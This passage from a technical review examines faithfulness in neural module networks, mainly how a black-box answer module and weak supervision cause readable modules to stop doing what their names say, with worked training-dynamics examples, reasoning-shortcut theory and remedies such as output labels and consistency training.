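To measure faithfulness, Subramanian and colleagues ran the correct program for each of the 215 questions, so that the parser's mistakes would not count against the modules. They measured F1 using the programs that the parser produced. The two results in the trade-off therefore come from different runs of the system, and mostly from different questions.

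Suppose the parser chooses extract-answer for the football question and gets "Lind", which raises F1. The researchers would score faithfulness on the same question by running the program with find, filter, find-max-num and relocate instead. They would then compare each module's weights, which a user of the system would never have seen, with the labels.

The 9.5 is thus a score for the remaining modules, including on questions where the parser would have bypassed them. It doesn't measure how much of the system's reasoning a person can inspect, and the two could differ in either direction. If the parser sends most questions of this kind to extract-answer, the modules with poor scores seldom run, and the main loss is that users have no steps to read. If it seldom uses extract-answer, users still get steps for most answers, but those steps are less trustworthy than they would be without the black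 box. Knowing the missing usage rate would also settle which case applies.

Every question in the set of 215 has a correct program with labeled module outputs, so the readable modules can express all of them. This strengthens the result in one respect, because the readable modules' outputs got worse even on questions that didn't need a black box, as Gupta and colleagues had predicted.

The first half of the researchers' conclusion, that the module encourages opaque reasoning, goes somewhat further than the score supports. The score shows that the modules' outputs moved away from what people expect, but not where the reasoning took place instead. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper about models that generate written reasoning before they act, separates two standards of evidence. Behavioral faithfulness can be judged by observing the steps, while mechanistic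 faithfulness requires intervening on them to see whether they help cause the result. The score for Text-NMN is observational evidence. To intervene, researchers could move find's weight from Lind's kick to Okafor's and check whether the answer changes to "Okafor". If the answer stayed the same, the later modules must have been getting their information from somewhere else.

### How far does the result extend?

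The comparison covers one dataset, one encoder and one black-box design. Many DROP questions need operations that the predefined modules lack, so a black-box module can help more there than on a dataset such as CLEVR, where the designers know every operation. The image half of the study had no module like extract-answer, and its programs were supplied in advance, so it did not test whether a parser would use readable or opaque steps. A larger encoder might make extract-answer more accurate and lead the parser to use it more often, but the experiment did not test this.

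The lack of program supervision may matter most. Subramanian and colleagues expected the harm to arise when the system has no correct programs to learn from. Another version of Text-NMN, which had hints about programs and module outputs, reached 65.7 F1 and a faithfulness score of 6.5, better on both measures than the two versions compared here. Their F1 scores of 63.5 and 60.8 were therefore not the best a modular system could achieve in 2020 at a given level of faithfulness. But the researchers did not report results for two systems that had program hints and differed only in extract-answer, so the size of the trade-off is unknown for a parser that has been shown when to use the readable modules.

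## Why does a black-box module affect the modules around it?

The find, filter and relocate modules had the same design in both versions of Text-NMN, but all three got worse faithfulness scores in the version that also contained extract-answer. Gupta and colleagues had predicted this harm because they expected a module that answers straight from the encoder's output to make the encoder do complex reasoning that nobody can read. They also expected that, without example programs, it would be hard to train the system to use its readable modules when a shortcut was available. They called combining black-box and readable modules an important challenge for future work.

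Subramanian and colleagues add that the extract-answer module takes training away from the readable modules. The three possible mechanisms therefore involve the modules, the encoder and the parser, and each can make the others worse.

### Lost training for the readable modules

A module learns from a question only if it helps to compute the answer. Suppose the parser sends the question about the longest field goal in the second quarter to extract-answer. Training compares the output with the correct answer, "Lind", and updates extract-answer and the encoder. The find, filter, find-max-num and relocate modules did not run, so they learn nothing from this question.

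The lack of training protects the modules when a question has no correct program, but it harms them when a question, like the one about field goals, could have trained them to perform their intended functions.

A module that receives no corrections may also get worse, because it shares an encoder with extract-answer. The weights in find suit the vectors the encoder produced when find last received a correction. If the encoder keeps changing to suit extract-answer, those weights may no longer fit its vectors. This could have happened in Text-NMN, but Subramanian and colleagues did not test for it.

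### Reasoning moves into the encoder

Extract-answer scores each passage word from that word's vector, so it can't compare 31 yards with 44 yards itself. It can pick "Lind" only if the vector for "Lind" already differs from those for "Reyes" and "Okafor" in a way that marks the answer. Training therefore changes the encoder until its vectors mark the answer, either because the encoder compares the kicks or because it relies on a simpler clue.

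The readable modules receive the same vectors, and the formula for find shows how the mark can affect them. For a question word with vector Qᵢ and a passage word with vector Pⱼ, find computes the score

Sᵢⱼ = a·Qᵢ + b·Pⱼ + c·(Qᵢ ∘ Pⱼ)

where a, b and c are lists of learned weights and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A softmax then turns the scores for all passage words into weights that add up to 1. The first term is the same for every passage word, so it cancels out. The last term depends on how the two words match, which is what find is supposed to judge.

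The middle term depends only on the passage word. If the vectors at Lind's kick mark it as the answer, training can adjust b to respond to that mark. The find module will then put its weight on that kick whatever question words it receives, so filter and find-max-num will no longer be needed to pick it out.

An encoder that processes the question and passage together can cause this problem even without a black-box module. Extract-answer adds strong pressure toward the problem, because the module can't work unless the encoder does the reasoning.

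The image experiments in Subramanian and colleagues' study offer some evidence that information from the encoder interferes with the modules. In the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" may already include the redness, so find[car] may return only red cars and make filter useless. The researchers therefore hid the words that a module was not supposed to use before the encoder computed that module's input. The faithfulness of find rose from 0.31 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%. In one example, find had missed every llama in a picture, presumably because the sentence also mentioned eating and no llama was eating. It found them when the other words were hidden.

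The improvement was modest, and relocate got worse, from 0.19 to 0.13. That system also had no module like extract-answer, so the result doesn't show how much a black box adds to the problem.

### The parser favors whatever works early

The parser's part in this follows from the training objective given earlier, the total probability of the right answer across programs:

J = Σ p(y\* | z) · p(z | q)

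Training increases log J. The derivative of a product equals the product times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∇ log J = Σ w(z) · [∇ log p(y\* | z) + ∇ log p(z | q)]

with w(z) = p(y\* | z) · p(z | q) / J.

Inside the brackets, ∇ log p(y\* | z) trains the modules in the program, and ∇ log p(z | q) trains the parser to choose that program. Both have the same weight w(z), the program's share of J. The weights add up to 1, so a larger weight for one program means less training for the others.

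Suppose the parser assigns probability 0.5 to the black-box module extract-answer and 0.5 to a program made of readable modules. Early in training, extract-answer gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and the readable program with probability 0.1. Then J = 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.25, and the weights are 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8 for extract-answer and 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 for the readable program.

The parser becomes less likely to choose the readable program, even though that program gets some credit. If the parser picks between whole programs with a softmax, the gradient on each program's score is w(z) − p(z | q), which is +0.3 for the black box and −0.3 for the readable program. In general, a program's score rises only if its chance of giving the right answer is higher than J, the current average.

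The next table shows two updates. For illustration, each update sets the parser's probabilities equal to the previous weights, and the chances of a right answer stay at 0.4 and 0.1. In real training, updates are much smaller, and the modules learn at the same time as the parser.

| | Parser's probability: black box | Parser's probability: readable | J | Weight: black box | Weight: readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
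| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After one update | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| After two updates | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Each update multiplies the odds in favor of the black box by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The readable program could still recover if it became more accurate than extract-answer, but by the last row of the table it has only about 2% of the training weight. A chain of modules that would be right 90% of the time with enough training may never get that training.

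Assuming equal starting probabilities also favors the readable program. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a parser to turn instructions into programs, using only the correct end result of each instruction. They point out that if every choice within a program starts equally likely, long programs start with far lower probabilities than short ones. With ten options at each step, a single call to extract-answer would start at 0.1 and a chain of four modules at 0.0001. With the same chances of a right answer as before, the readable program's weight would be about 0.00025. It might be zero, because in practice the sum covers only the programs that the parser ranks highest. Rules about which modules fit together would make the real numbers less extreme.

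Training on other questions may not correct the parser's bias toward extract-answer. In Guu and colleagues' data, at least 1,600 programs on average produced the right result for each example, and nearly all of them had the wrong meaning. These wrong programs tend to differ from one example to the next, so their effects on the parser can cancel out, while the correct reading of a phrase like "yellow hat" keeps recurring. But extract-answer is the same program for every question, so its effects add up instead. Each success makes the parser more likely to choose it, including on similar questions that the readable modules could answer.

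### Does an early lead decide the outcome?

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested how much the starting probabilities matter. Each question was whether one letter or digit in an image was, for example, to the left of another. The system could connect its three modules as a tree, in which two modules each handle one object and the third compares them, or as a chain, in which the modules run in sequence. Training summed over the two layouts as J sums over programs.

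In the hardest training set, each object was paired with only one other object when it came first in a question, and the test used new pairs. With one type of module, training found the better layout, a tree, only when the tree started with a higher probability. When it started at 0.1, it ended at 0.00, and the system got 47.5% of the test questions wrong, about as bad as guessing. When it started at 0.5, it ended at 0.94, and the error rate was 0.8%.

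The starting point did not always decide the outcome. With another type of module, an even start on the same training set stayed roughly even. With more varied training questions, three of five runs with those modules came to favor the tree after starting at 0.1. Neither layout was a black box, so the experiment supports the general argument about early leads but does not test extract-answer.

Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, call the extreme case module collapse. A module that does better early on gets more use and therefore more training, until the system uses hardly anything else. They found that slowing the learning of the component that chooses modules helps stabilize early training, though not in every setting. Gupta and colleagues gave their readable programs a head start by spending the first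 five passes through the training data only on questions with hints.

The parser and the modules can also keep each other stuck on a bad program. Gupta and colleagues give the example of relocate(find()), a program for the field goal question that has no step for the quarter or the distance. Training on it pushes find to return only Lind's kick. Once find does that, the program works, so the parser becomes more likely to choose it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyzes a similar deadlock between a network that selects part of the input and another that predicts from the selection. Neither network does better by changing alone, because each has adapted to the other's mistake.

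Guu and colleagues tried to weaken early leads by raising each weight to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example above become 0.67 and 0.33. With β = 0, every program that produces the right result gets equal weight. This raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% on the task with the most complex programs, but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% on another. Their programs either succeed or fail, but in an NMN almost every program gives the right answer some probability, so equal weights would also reward nearly useless programs.

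A newer example comes from a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network trained to respond in text to questions about images. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a VLM operations such as zooming in on part of an image. The model was already good at reasoning in text but poor at using the new operations, and many training questions didn't require them. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model used the operations less and less.

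However, an opaque path does not always take over. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds one to a system that otherwise predicts from concepts people can read, and switches it off at random during training. The path mainly helped with classes that the concepts alone could not predict, which is the role intended for extract-answer.

### Separating the mechanisms

Subramanian and colleagues measured only the combined effect of adding extract-answer, which changed the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5. The three mechanisms are inferences about the cause of that change. Because the faithfulness test used correct programs, the parser's preference can only have done harm during training, either by leaving the readable modules fewer questions to train on or by giving extract-answer more influence over the encoder.

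Guiding the parser to the right programs is also not enough. Text-NMN scored 11.2 when it was trained with program hints for 4,000 questions but no hints about module outputs, worse than both versions without program hints.

Researchers could separate the causes by giving extract-answer its own copy of BERT, so that training that module would not change the vectors that the readable modules use. If the faithfulness score then returned to about 6.9, the shared encoder would be the main cause. If it stayed near 9.5, lost training would be the more likely cause.

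Freezing the shared encoder would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret. It would stop reasoning from moving into the encoder, but probably also make extract-answer much less accurate, because a small network can't do much with fixed vectors. The parser would then choose extract-answer less often, so better faithfulness could come from either keeping reasoning out of the encoder or using extract-answer less. To test the effect of lost training separately, researchers could record which questions the parser sends to extract-answer and train the version without that module on the remaining questions.

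No published study appears to have tried these changes on an NMN with a black-box answer module. D'Amario and colleagues tested separate image encoders, the nearest equivalent to giving extract-answer its own encoder. However, they used networks without a black-box module and measured accuracy on new combinations, not faithfulness.

Concept bottleneck models provide a closer parallel to freezing. These models predict human-named concepts, then use those concepts to predict the answer. Designers can train both parts together, or train the concept part first and freeze it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that both approaches had error rates comparable to those of ordinary end-to-end networks. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), freezing reduces the leakage of extra information through the concepts, because the accuracy of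 the final answer never influences how the model learns them.

Results from a recent VLM are harder to interpret. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the model on geometry questions, rewarding correct answers in the right format and letting training update the image encoder. After 400 training steps, accuracy on the geometry questions had risen from 17.5% to about 44%, but accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates had fallen from 45.5% to about 41%.

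This skill hardly changed in shorter, 100-step runs with a frozen image encoder, but the runs with a trainable encoder had not lost any of it by step 100 either. Their skill declined later, and no frozen run lasted long enough for comparison. Freezing the image encoder also leaves the language part of a VLM free to change. Three runs with frozen encoders that trained on blank gray images each lost 45 to 51 of the 600 pairs of plots in the test, all of which the original model had read correctly.

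## Do predefined modules do what their names say?

Text-NMN's modules were unreliable even in the version without extract-answer, so a black-box answer module can't be the only cause of misleading steps. The image half of the study by Subramanian and colleagues isolates the other causes better, because its system, Visual-NMN, has no such module and runs on correct programs. A bypass around the modules or a badly chosen program therefore can't explain any misleading steps in Visual-NMN.

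Visual-NMN decides whether a sentence from NLVR2 is true of a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph, and each module gives every box a probability. Unlike the weights in Text-NMN, these probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the find module can give a high probability to every box that contains a dog. The vectors for words and boxes come from LXMERT, a pretrained network that processes the sentence and the boxes together.

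### Three ways to count

Every program in this task contains a count module. Even "there is a dog" becomes a check that the count is at least 1. Training corrections pass through count before reaching find and filter, so the design of count affects what those two modules learn.

Sum-count, the simplest of the three designs, adds up the probabilities of all the boxes. It has no parameters, so training can fix a wrong count only by changing the probabilities. It counts a dog twice if two overlapping boxes both contain it. It also returns a count of one if twenty boxes each have a 5% probability of containing a dog.

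Graph-count corrects for both problems with fewer than 300 parameters. It treats the boxes as points in a network and learns to group overlapping boxes and ignore those with low probabilities. Like Sum-count, it has no access to the image features.

Layer-count multiplies each box's feature vector vᵢ by the box's probability pᵢ, adds up the results, and passes the total Σ pᵢvᵢ through a small neural network that outputs a number. Because the feature vectors contain information about the objects, this network can learn to do some of the finding and filtering itself.

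### Scoring the boxes

To measure faithfulness, experts drew the correct boxes for each module in 536 examples. Their boxes rarely match the detector's exactly, so Subramanian and colleagues count two boxes as aligned if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. For example, two squares with sides of 10, one shifted sideways by 3, share an area of 70 and together cover 130. The ratio is 0.54, so they align. With a shift of 4, the ratio is 60 / 140 = 0.43, and they don't align.

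A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that align with an expert's box, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that align with a selected one. F1 combines the two as it does for DROP answers, but on a scale from 0 to 1. The published score is the average over examples.

The highest possible average is 0.89, because modules can only select from the boxes the detector proposes, and sometimes none of them fits the object. The maximum is only 0.75 for relocate, which often has to locate something small, such as a dog's tongue.

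The three designs gave these results:

| System | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness F1, all modules | find | filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7 | – | – | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Highest possible faithfulness | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Layer-count scored half a point below the system without modules, a difference small enough to be chance on a test set of under 6,000 examples. But what its find module did had little to do with its name. For the sentence "there are three people", find gave most of the boxes a probability of about 34%, whether or not they contained a person, and count still returned 3. Sum-count could not have done this, because it would have returned about 12 if all 36 boxes in a photograph had a probability of 34%.

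Replacing Layer-count with Graph-count cost 1.6 points of accuracy and raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28.

The modules were more indiscriminate under Layer-count than its average precision and recall suggest. Precision and recall both averaged 0.39, which would give an F1 of 0.39 if every example had those values. The actual F1 was 0.11, so precision and recall were seldom high on the same example. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples, 7% of those selected under Layer-count were correct, compared with 20% under Graph-count and 25% under Sum-count.

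Layer-count's low ranking doesn't depend on the details of the scoring. It also came last when the scoring pooled the boxes, averaged over individual uses of a module, or didn't penalize boxes that partly overlapped a correct one. The significance test is less informative about the count designs because it compares Layer-count with a version of Graph-count that also had restricted word inputs and extra training for find and filter.

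A score of 0.28 is still far below 0.89. Removing the image features from the count module prevented one kind of interference, but it didn't train the find module to locate objects reliably. Performance also varied widely by object. In the error analysis, find scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells and 0.05 for safety pins. Someone who checked the module only on dogs would trust it too much on safety pins.

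### When find does the work of filter

Suppose a photograph contains two black dogs and a brown one, and the sentence is "There are two black dogs." The program finds the dogs, keeps the black ones, counts them and compares the count with 2. The find module might instead return only the black dogs:

| Step | Intended output | Output if find does both jobs |
|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | three dogs | the two black dogs |
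| filter[black] | the two black dogs | the same two dogs |
| count | 2 | 2 |
| Answer | true | true |

Both versions give the right answer, although filter has nothing left to remove in the second. The faithfulness score would reveal the problem, but it would drop only a little in this case. The find module has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8, and filter gets a perfect score.

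The same behavior should cause an error on "All the dogs are black", because both counts would be 2 and the system would wrongly answer "true". Training on sentences like this should therefore bring `find` closer to its intended function. Yet Subramanian and colleagues illustrate the problem with this same sentence. In their example, `find` missed one of the dogs, and the system still correctly answered "false".

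A program's answer can depend on probabilities that the selected boxes don't show. Suppose a photograph contains one black dog and one brown dog, and find gives them probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4. Find misses the brown dog, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If filter then lowers the brown dog's probability to 0, Sum-count returns 1.4 for all dogs and 1.0 for black dogs. The equal module treats each count as the center of a bell curve and calculates the probability that the two whole numbers match. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, this probability is 0.44, and the answer is "false". A person looking at the selected boxes would see one dog at both steps and expect "true".

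This also makes wrong answers hard to trace. If `filter` passes on everything it receives, an inspector can't tell whether `filter` is broken or whether `find` had already removed the brown dog.

Gupta argues that such behavior should also hurt performance when a program combines the modules in a new way. The image experiments did not support this. Subramanian and colleagues tested systems on programs longer than those in training, on programs with more than one filter after training on programs with at most one, and on a combination of modules that never occurred together in training. The most faithful system did no better than the others, and the least faithful tended to do best. On DROP, however, training with labels for module outputs improved both faithfulness and performance on new kinds of questions.

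### Removing the sorting modules

A module can end up doing another module's work because it has too much capacity or because the other module is missing. In Text-NMN, the program for the longest touchdown is find-max-num(find[touchdown]). Without find-max-num, the program is only find[touchdown], so training pushes find itself to return the longest touchdown.

To test this, Subramanian and colleagues trained Text-NMN without its sorting and comparison modules. They report that accuracy fell slightly and that faithfulness deteriorated to 8.4, on the scale where lower is better. They don't state what they compared it with, and their results contain two candidates:

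| Text-NMN trained with program hints | F1 | Overall faithfulness | find | find-num and find-date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints about module outputs | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Hints about module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| No sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

Accuracy is lower than in both other versions, so it doesn't show which one is the baseline. The faithfulness score of 8.4 is worse than 6.5 but better than 11.2, so "deteriorated" makes sense only if the baseline is the version with hints about module outputs, which scored 6.5. Gupta's thesis repeats the figures and the wording without naming the baseline.

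The comparison is fair only if the system without sorting modules had the same hints, and the paper doesn't report whether it did. If it had none, the right baseline would be 11.2, and removing the modules would have made the remaining modules more faithful, which is the opposite of what the researchers concluded. The 6.5 baseline is more likely the right one, but this experiment is weaker evidence than the one with extract-answer, where the two versions are clearly labeled.

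One published example fits their explanation. In a passage with several touchdown runs, the find module trained without sorting missed a run of only 2 yards. A module that has learned to favor long runs would be likely to make this kind of mistake, though a single example could have other causes.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The two versions of find on the dog photograph are a case of a more general problem that also affects neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network identifies concepts in the input and fixed rules derive the answer from them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible while its concepts differ from the true ones. More training can't remove a shortcut, because the shortcut already fits the training answers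 as well as possible.

Adding handwritten digits gives a simple example. A network labels two images with digits, and a fixed rule adds the labels. Training uses only the correct sum. Suppose that every training pair happens to contain one even and one odd digit, and the network applies the same classifier to each image separately. The classifier could then learn to label every even digit one too high and every odd digit one too low:

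| Images | Correct sum | Labels | Sum of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 11 | 5 and 6 | 11 |
| 8 and 3 | 11 | 9 and 2 | 11 |
| 8 and 9 | 17 | 9 and 8 | 17 |

All ten digits have the wrong label, yet every sum is right. The rule computes the answer from the labels, whereas Layer-count can largely ignore the probabilities from find. The displayed steps produced the answer, but they don't mean what their names suggest.

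A formula from Marconato and colleagues counts the solutions of this kind. Let g be the true concepts, here a pair of digits, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Let α be a possible labeling, which replaces the true concepts with the network's labels. The formula counts the labelings for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that can occur in the training data. The correct labeling always satisfies this condition, so the count is at least 1. Any others are shortcuts.

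In the digit example, the count is exactly 2. If one even digit's label is too high by c, every odd digit's label must be too low by c, so every other even digit's label must also be too high by c. Labels must be between 0 and 9, so the digit 0 rules out a negative c and the digit 8 rules out any c above 1. That leaves the correct labeling (c = 0) and the shortcut (c = 1).

A count of 1 rules out shortcuts if each image determines its concepts, the concepts determine the answer, the rule is correct, and the network fits the training answers perfectly. Under these conditions, it also rules out random mixtures of labelings, because the formula would have counted the labelings in the mixture.

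The count depends on the rule, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network, and changing any of them can help:

- Adding a training pair with two even digits removes the shortcut. Two images of 4 would get the labels 5 and 5, and their sum would be 10 instead of 8.
- Training the same classifier to predict products as well as sums also works. The product of 4 and 7 is 28, but the shortcut gives 5 × 6 = 30.
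- One image with the correct label "4" is enough in this example, because it fixes c at 0.
- Requiring the network to give different concepts different labels, which is how Marconato and colleagues model the effect of training it to reconstruct its input, doesn't help here. The shortcut only swaps labels, so no two digits share one.

The design of the network matters most in this example. A network that labels both images together can assign them any pair of digits with the right sum, which raises the number of labelings that fit the same training data from 2 to about 6 × 10³⁹. Training on every possible pair of digits would still leave shortcuts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that such a network may swap the labels of the left and right digits and still get every sum right.

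Their example of the danger is a self-driving car with a rule to stop for red lights and pedestrians. The car can follow this rule perfectly while classifying pedestrians as red lights, so the reason it displays for stopping at a pedestrian would be wrong. If an ambulance reused the same concepts with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive toward a pedestrian.

A few labels can make a large difference. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, trained networks on sums of handwritten digits. Nine pairs of digits sum to 10, and a network could label all of them 8 and 2. An earlier method, which chose among the possible pairs using only the network's own predictions, labeled 27% of digits correctly. Their method, with one labeled image per digit, reached 96%. Their method also considered several possible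 pairs at a time, but they found that this was not enough without the labeled images.

Labels like these are easy to collect for ten digits but much harder to collect for the outputs of find on photographs, where the possible objects range from dogs to safety pins. NMNs also leave more room for error than the theory covers, because it assumes that fixed rules process the concepts, whereas a learned module such as Layer-count can change how it uses its inputs.

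### What people can predict from the steps

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, tested with people whether a system's steps are useful to someone reading them, which comparing module outputs with human annotations doesn't test. Their system, Stack-NMN, answers CLEVR questions with modules that pass attention maps to each other. At each step it runs all its modules and takes a weighted average of their results, usually with nearly all the weight on one module. Because it never has to choose a single module, the system can learn which modules to use from answers alone, though it can also train on correct programs.

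The researchers compared both versions with MAC, whose steps are visible but have no names. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, do two kinds of task. In one, the workers saw the steps and the answer and rated how clear the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 4. In the other, they saw the steps without the answer and predicted whether the system had answered correctly. Half of the 200 examples for each system were failures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

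| System | CLEVR accuracy (%) | Clarity, 1 to 4 | Correct predictions (%), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained on correct programs | 96.5 | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 |
| Stack-NMN, trained on answers only | 93.0 | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 |

People found the named modules much clearer than MAC's steps. But the version rated clearest had the lowest score when workers predicted whether the model's answer was right. Its interval includes 50%, which is chance, so the workers may have learned nothing from its steps about whether the answer was right. Their predictions were clearly better than chance only for the version trained on answers alone, and they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

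Hu and colleagues suspect that training on correct programs teaches the system to imitate those programs, whether or not they match how it solves the problem. The version trained only on answers has no programs to imitate, so the modules it chooses may better reflect how it solves the problem.

That explanation fits the results on NLVR2, where correct programs did not produce faithful modules, but the human study is too small to establish it. The 8-point gap between the two versions of Stack-NMN and the 6-point gap between the better version and MAC could both be chance. The failures also came from different questions. The version trained on answers alone fails about twice as often as the other, so its failures may include easier questions, where a person can spot the mistake. Showing workers the same questions for every system would have removed that difference.

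## How can reliance on an opaque path be measured and reduced?

Subramanian and colleagues trained modules directly on the correct output for each module, because neither the final answer nor the correct program specifies those outputs. This made the steps more faithful in both of their systems.

### Labels for module outputs

On DROP, Text-NMN received extra training on the outputs of find-num and find-date, the modules that pick out numbers and dates. Hand-written rules produced the labels. For example, a rule might take the number closest to each mention of a field goal as one that find-num should return. Such rules make mistakes and cover few questions, but with them nobody has to annotate passages.

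These labels explain the earlier improvement in faithfulness, from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and they didn't lower F1. Modules without labels improved too. The score for filter fell from 16.9 to 10.7, probably because find-num uses the weights that earlier modules pass to it, so correcting its output also corrects theirs.

For NLVR2, which uses photographs, Subramanian and colleagues took the labels from another dataset, GQA. It contains questions about images together with their programs, and people had drawn boxes around the objects in those images. The researchers chose questions that need only the find and filter modules, such as "Are there any red cars?", and trained the two modules on them before training on NLVR2. A box from the object detector counted as correct if its overlap ratio with a human-drawn box was above 0.75, and as wrong if it was below 0.25. Boxes in between had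 no label. A find module that gives every box a probability of 34%, as happened with the most flexible count module, does badly on this task even if the total is right.

They combined this pretraining with decontextualized inputs, which means hiding the words that a module isn't supposed to use. Hiding words needs no labels for module outputs, but it needs a program that assigns words to each module. Here the programs came from crowd workers' breakdowns of the sentences. Hiding words also takes more computation, because the encoder must process the image again for each different selection of words.

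All four systems below use Graph-count. Higher faithfulness is better here, up to a maximum of 0.89.

| Remedy | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness, all modules | find | filter | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Hidden words | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Pretraining | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Both | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

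Pretraining alone did not reduce accuracy. Using both remedies raised faithfulness by 0.19, more than the 0.05 and 0.08 they added separately. One possible reason is that pretraining trains the find module to recognize cars, and hiding the word "red" stops later training from turning the module back into a detector of red cars.

The combined system is 3 points less accurate than LXMERT without modules, and its steps are still unreliable. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples, only 34% of the boxes the modules selected were correct, up from 20% with neither remedy.

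### Did the labeled systems still have a black box?

The DROP result is less informative about the trade-off because it is unclear whether the systems with program hints still contained extract-answer. The paper lists extract-answer among Text-NMN's modules, but specifies its presence or absence only for the two versions without program hints.

If the labeled system included the extract-answer black box, then good supervision can keep the readable modules fairly faithful even when a black box is available, and weak supervision would be a major cause of the trade-off. If it didn't, the result doesn't show whether supervision has that effect. Program hints and output labels together would then have raised F1 from 60.8 to 65.7 without any black box, a gain of 4.9 points compared with 2.7 from extract-answer.

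The module scores don't show whether the system with program hints but no output labels included extract-answer. Its find score of 13.7 is close to the 13.3 of the unhinted version with extract-answer, but its relocate score of 1.5 is close to the 1.3 of the unhinted version without it. This uncertainty also affects how to interpret the system's poor overall score of 11.2 (lower is better). Program hints seem to have done a lot of harm if the right comparison is the version without extract-answer, which scored 6.9, but much less if it is the version with extract-answer, which scored 9.5.

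### Consistency instead of labels

*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to improve the modules without labeling their outputs. "How many field goals were scored?" and "Who kicked the longest field goal?" both begin by finding the field goals, so the `find` module should return the same weights for both. Training can therefore penalize any difference between the two outputs.

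The penalty is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of weights p and q are:

D = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In the invented football passage, suppose find gives each of the three kicks a weight of 1/3 for the counting question. For the question about the longest kick, suppose it also does what find-max-num should do, giving Reyes's kick a weight of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. D is then 2.96. If find gave the same weights for both questions, D would be 0.

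D is also 0 if both outputs put 0.98 on Reyes, so the outputs for a pair of questions can match and both be wrong. Gupta and colleagues had this problem when training on questions about maximums, minimums and counts. They linked questions through an added one, such as "What were the field goals?", which needed no answer label. When they linked only maximum and count questions, F1 on counting rose from 36.2 to 43.0, but the faithfulness score only fell from 110.4 to 99.2. Including minimum questions raised F1 on counting to 58.8 and lowered the faithfulness score to 25.9. The output for the added question can't match both the longest kick and the shortest, so the easiest way to satisfy all the links is to find every field goal.

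On the full set of questions, the method improved faithfulness from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better) and F1 from 70.3 to 73.5. The black-box system MTMSN scored an F1 of 72.8 on the same questions. But the modules covered all of these questions, and every training question came with its correct program. Consistency removes the need for output labels, but it doesn't help with questions that have no program.

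### Do faithful modules handle new questions better?

If the `find` module really finds all the field goals, it should still work when a new program uses its output differently. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on DROP by training on questions about maximums and "greater than", then evaluating on minimums and "less than", with correct programs supplied. The system scored 32.3 F1 without output labels and 78.3 with them.

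A gain that large makes sense for this test. A find module that has learned to return only the longest kick leaves find-min-num with no shorter kick to select, so the shortcut that worked in training fails completely.

The image tests described earlier showed no such benefit, but they isolate the effect of faithfulness less well than the DROP comparison, where only the labels differed. The image systems differed in their count modules as well as in their faithfulness, and the flexible Layer-count may simply be better at counting. The new image programs also don't necessarily break a shortcut the way swapping "longest" for "shortest" does.

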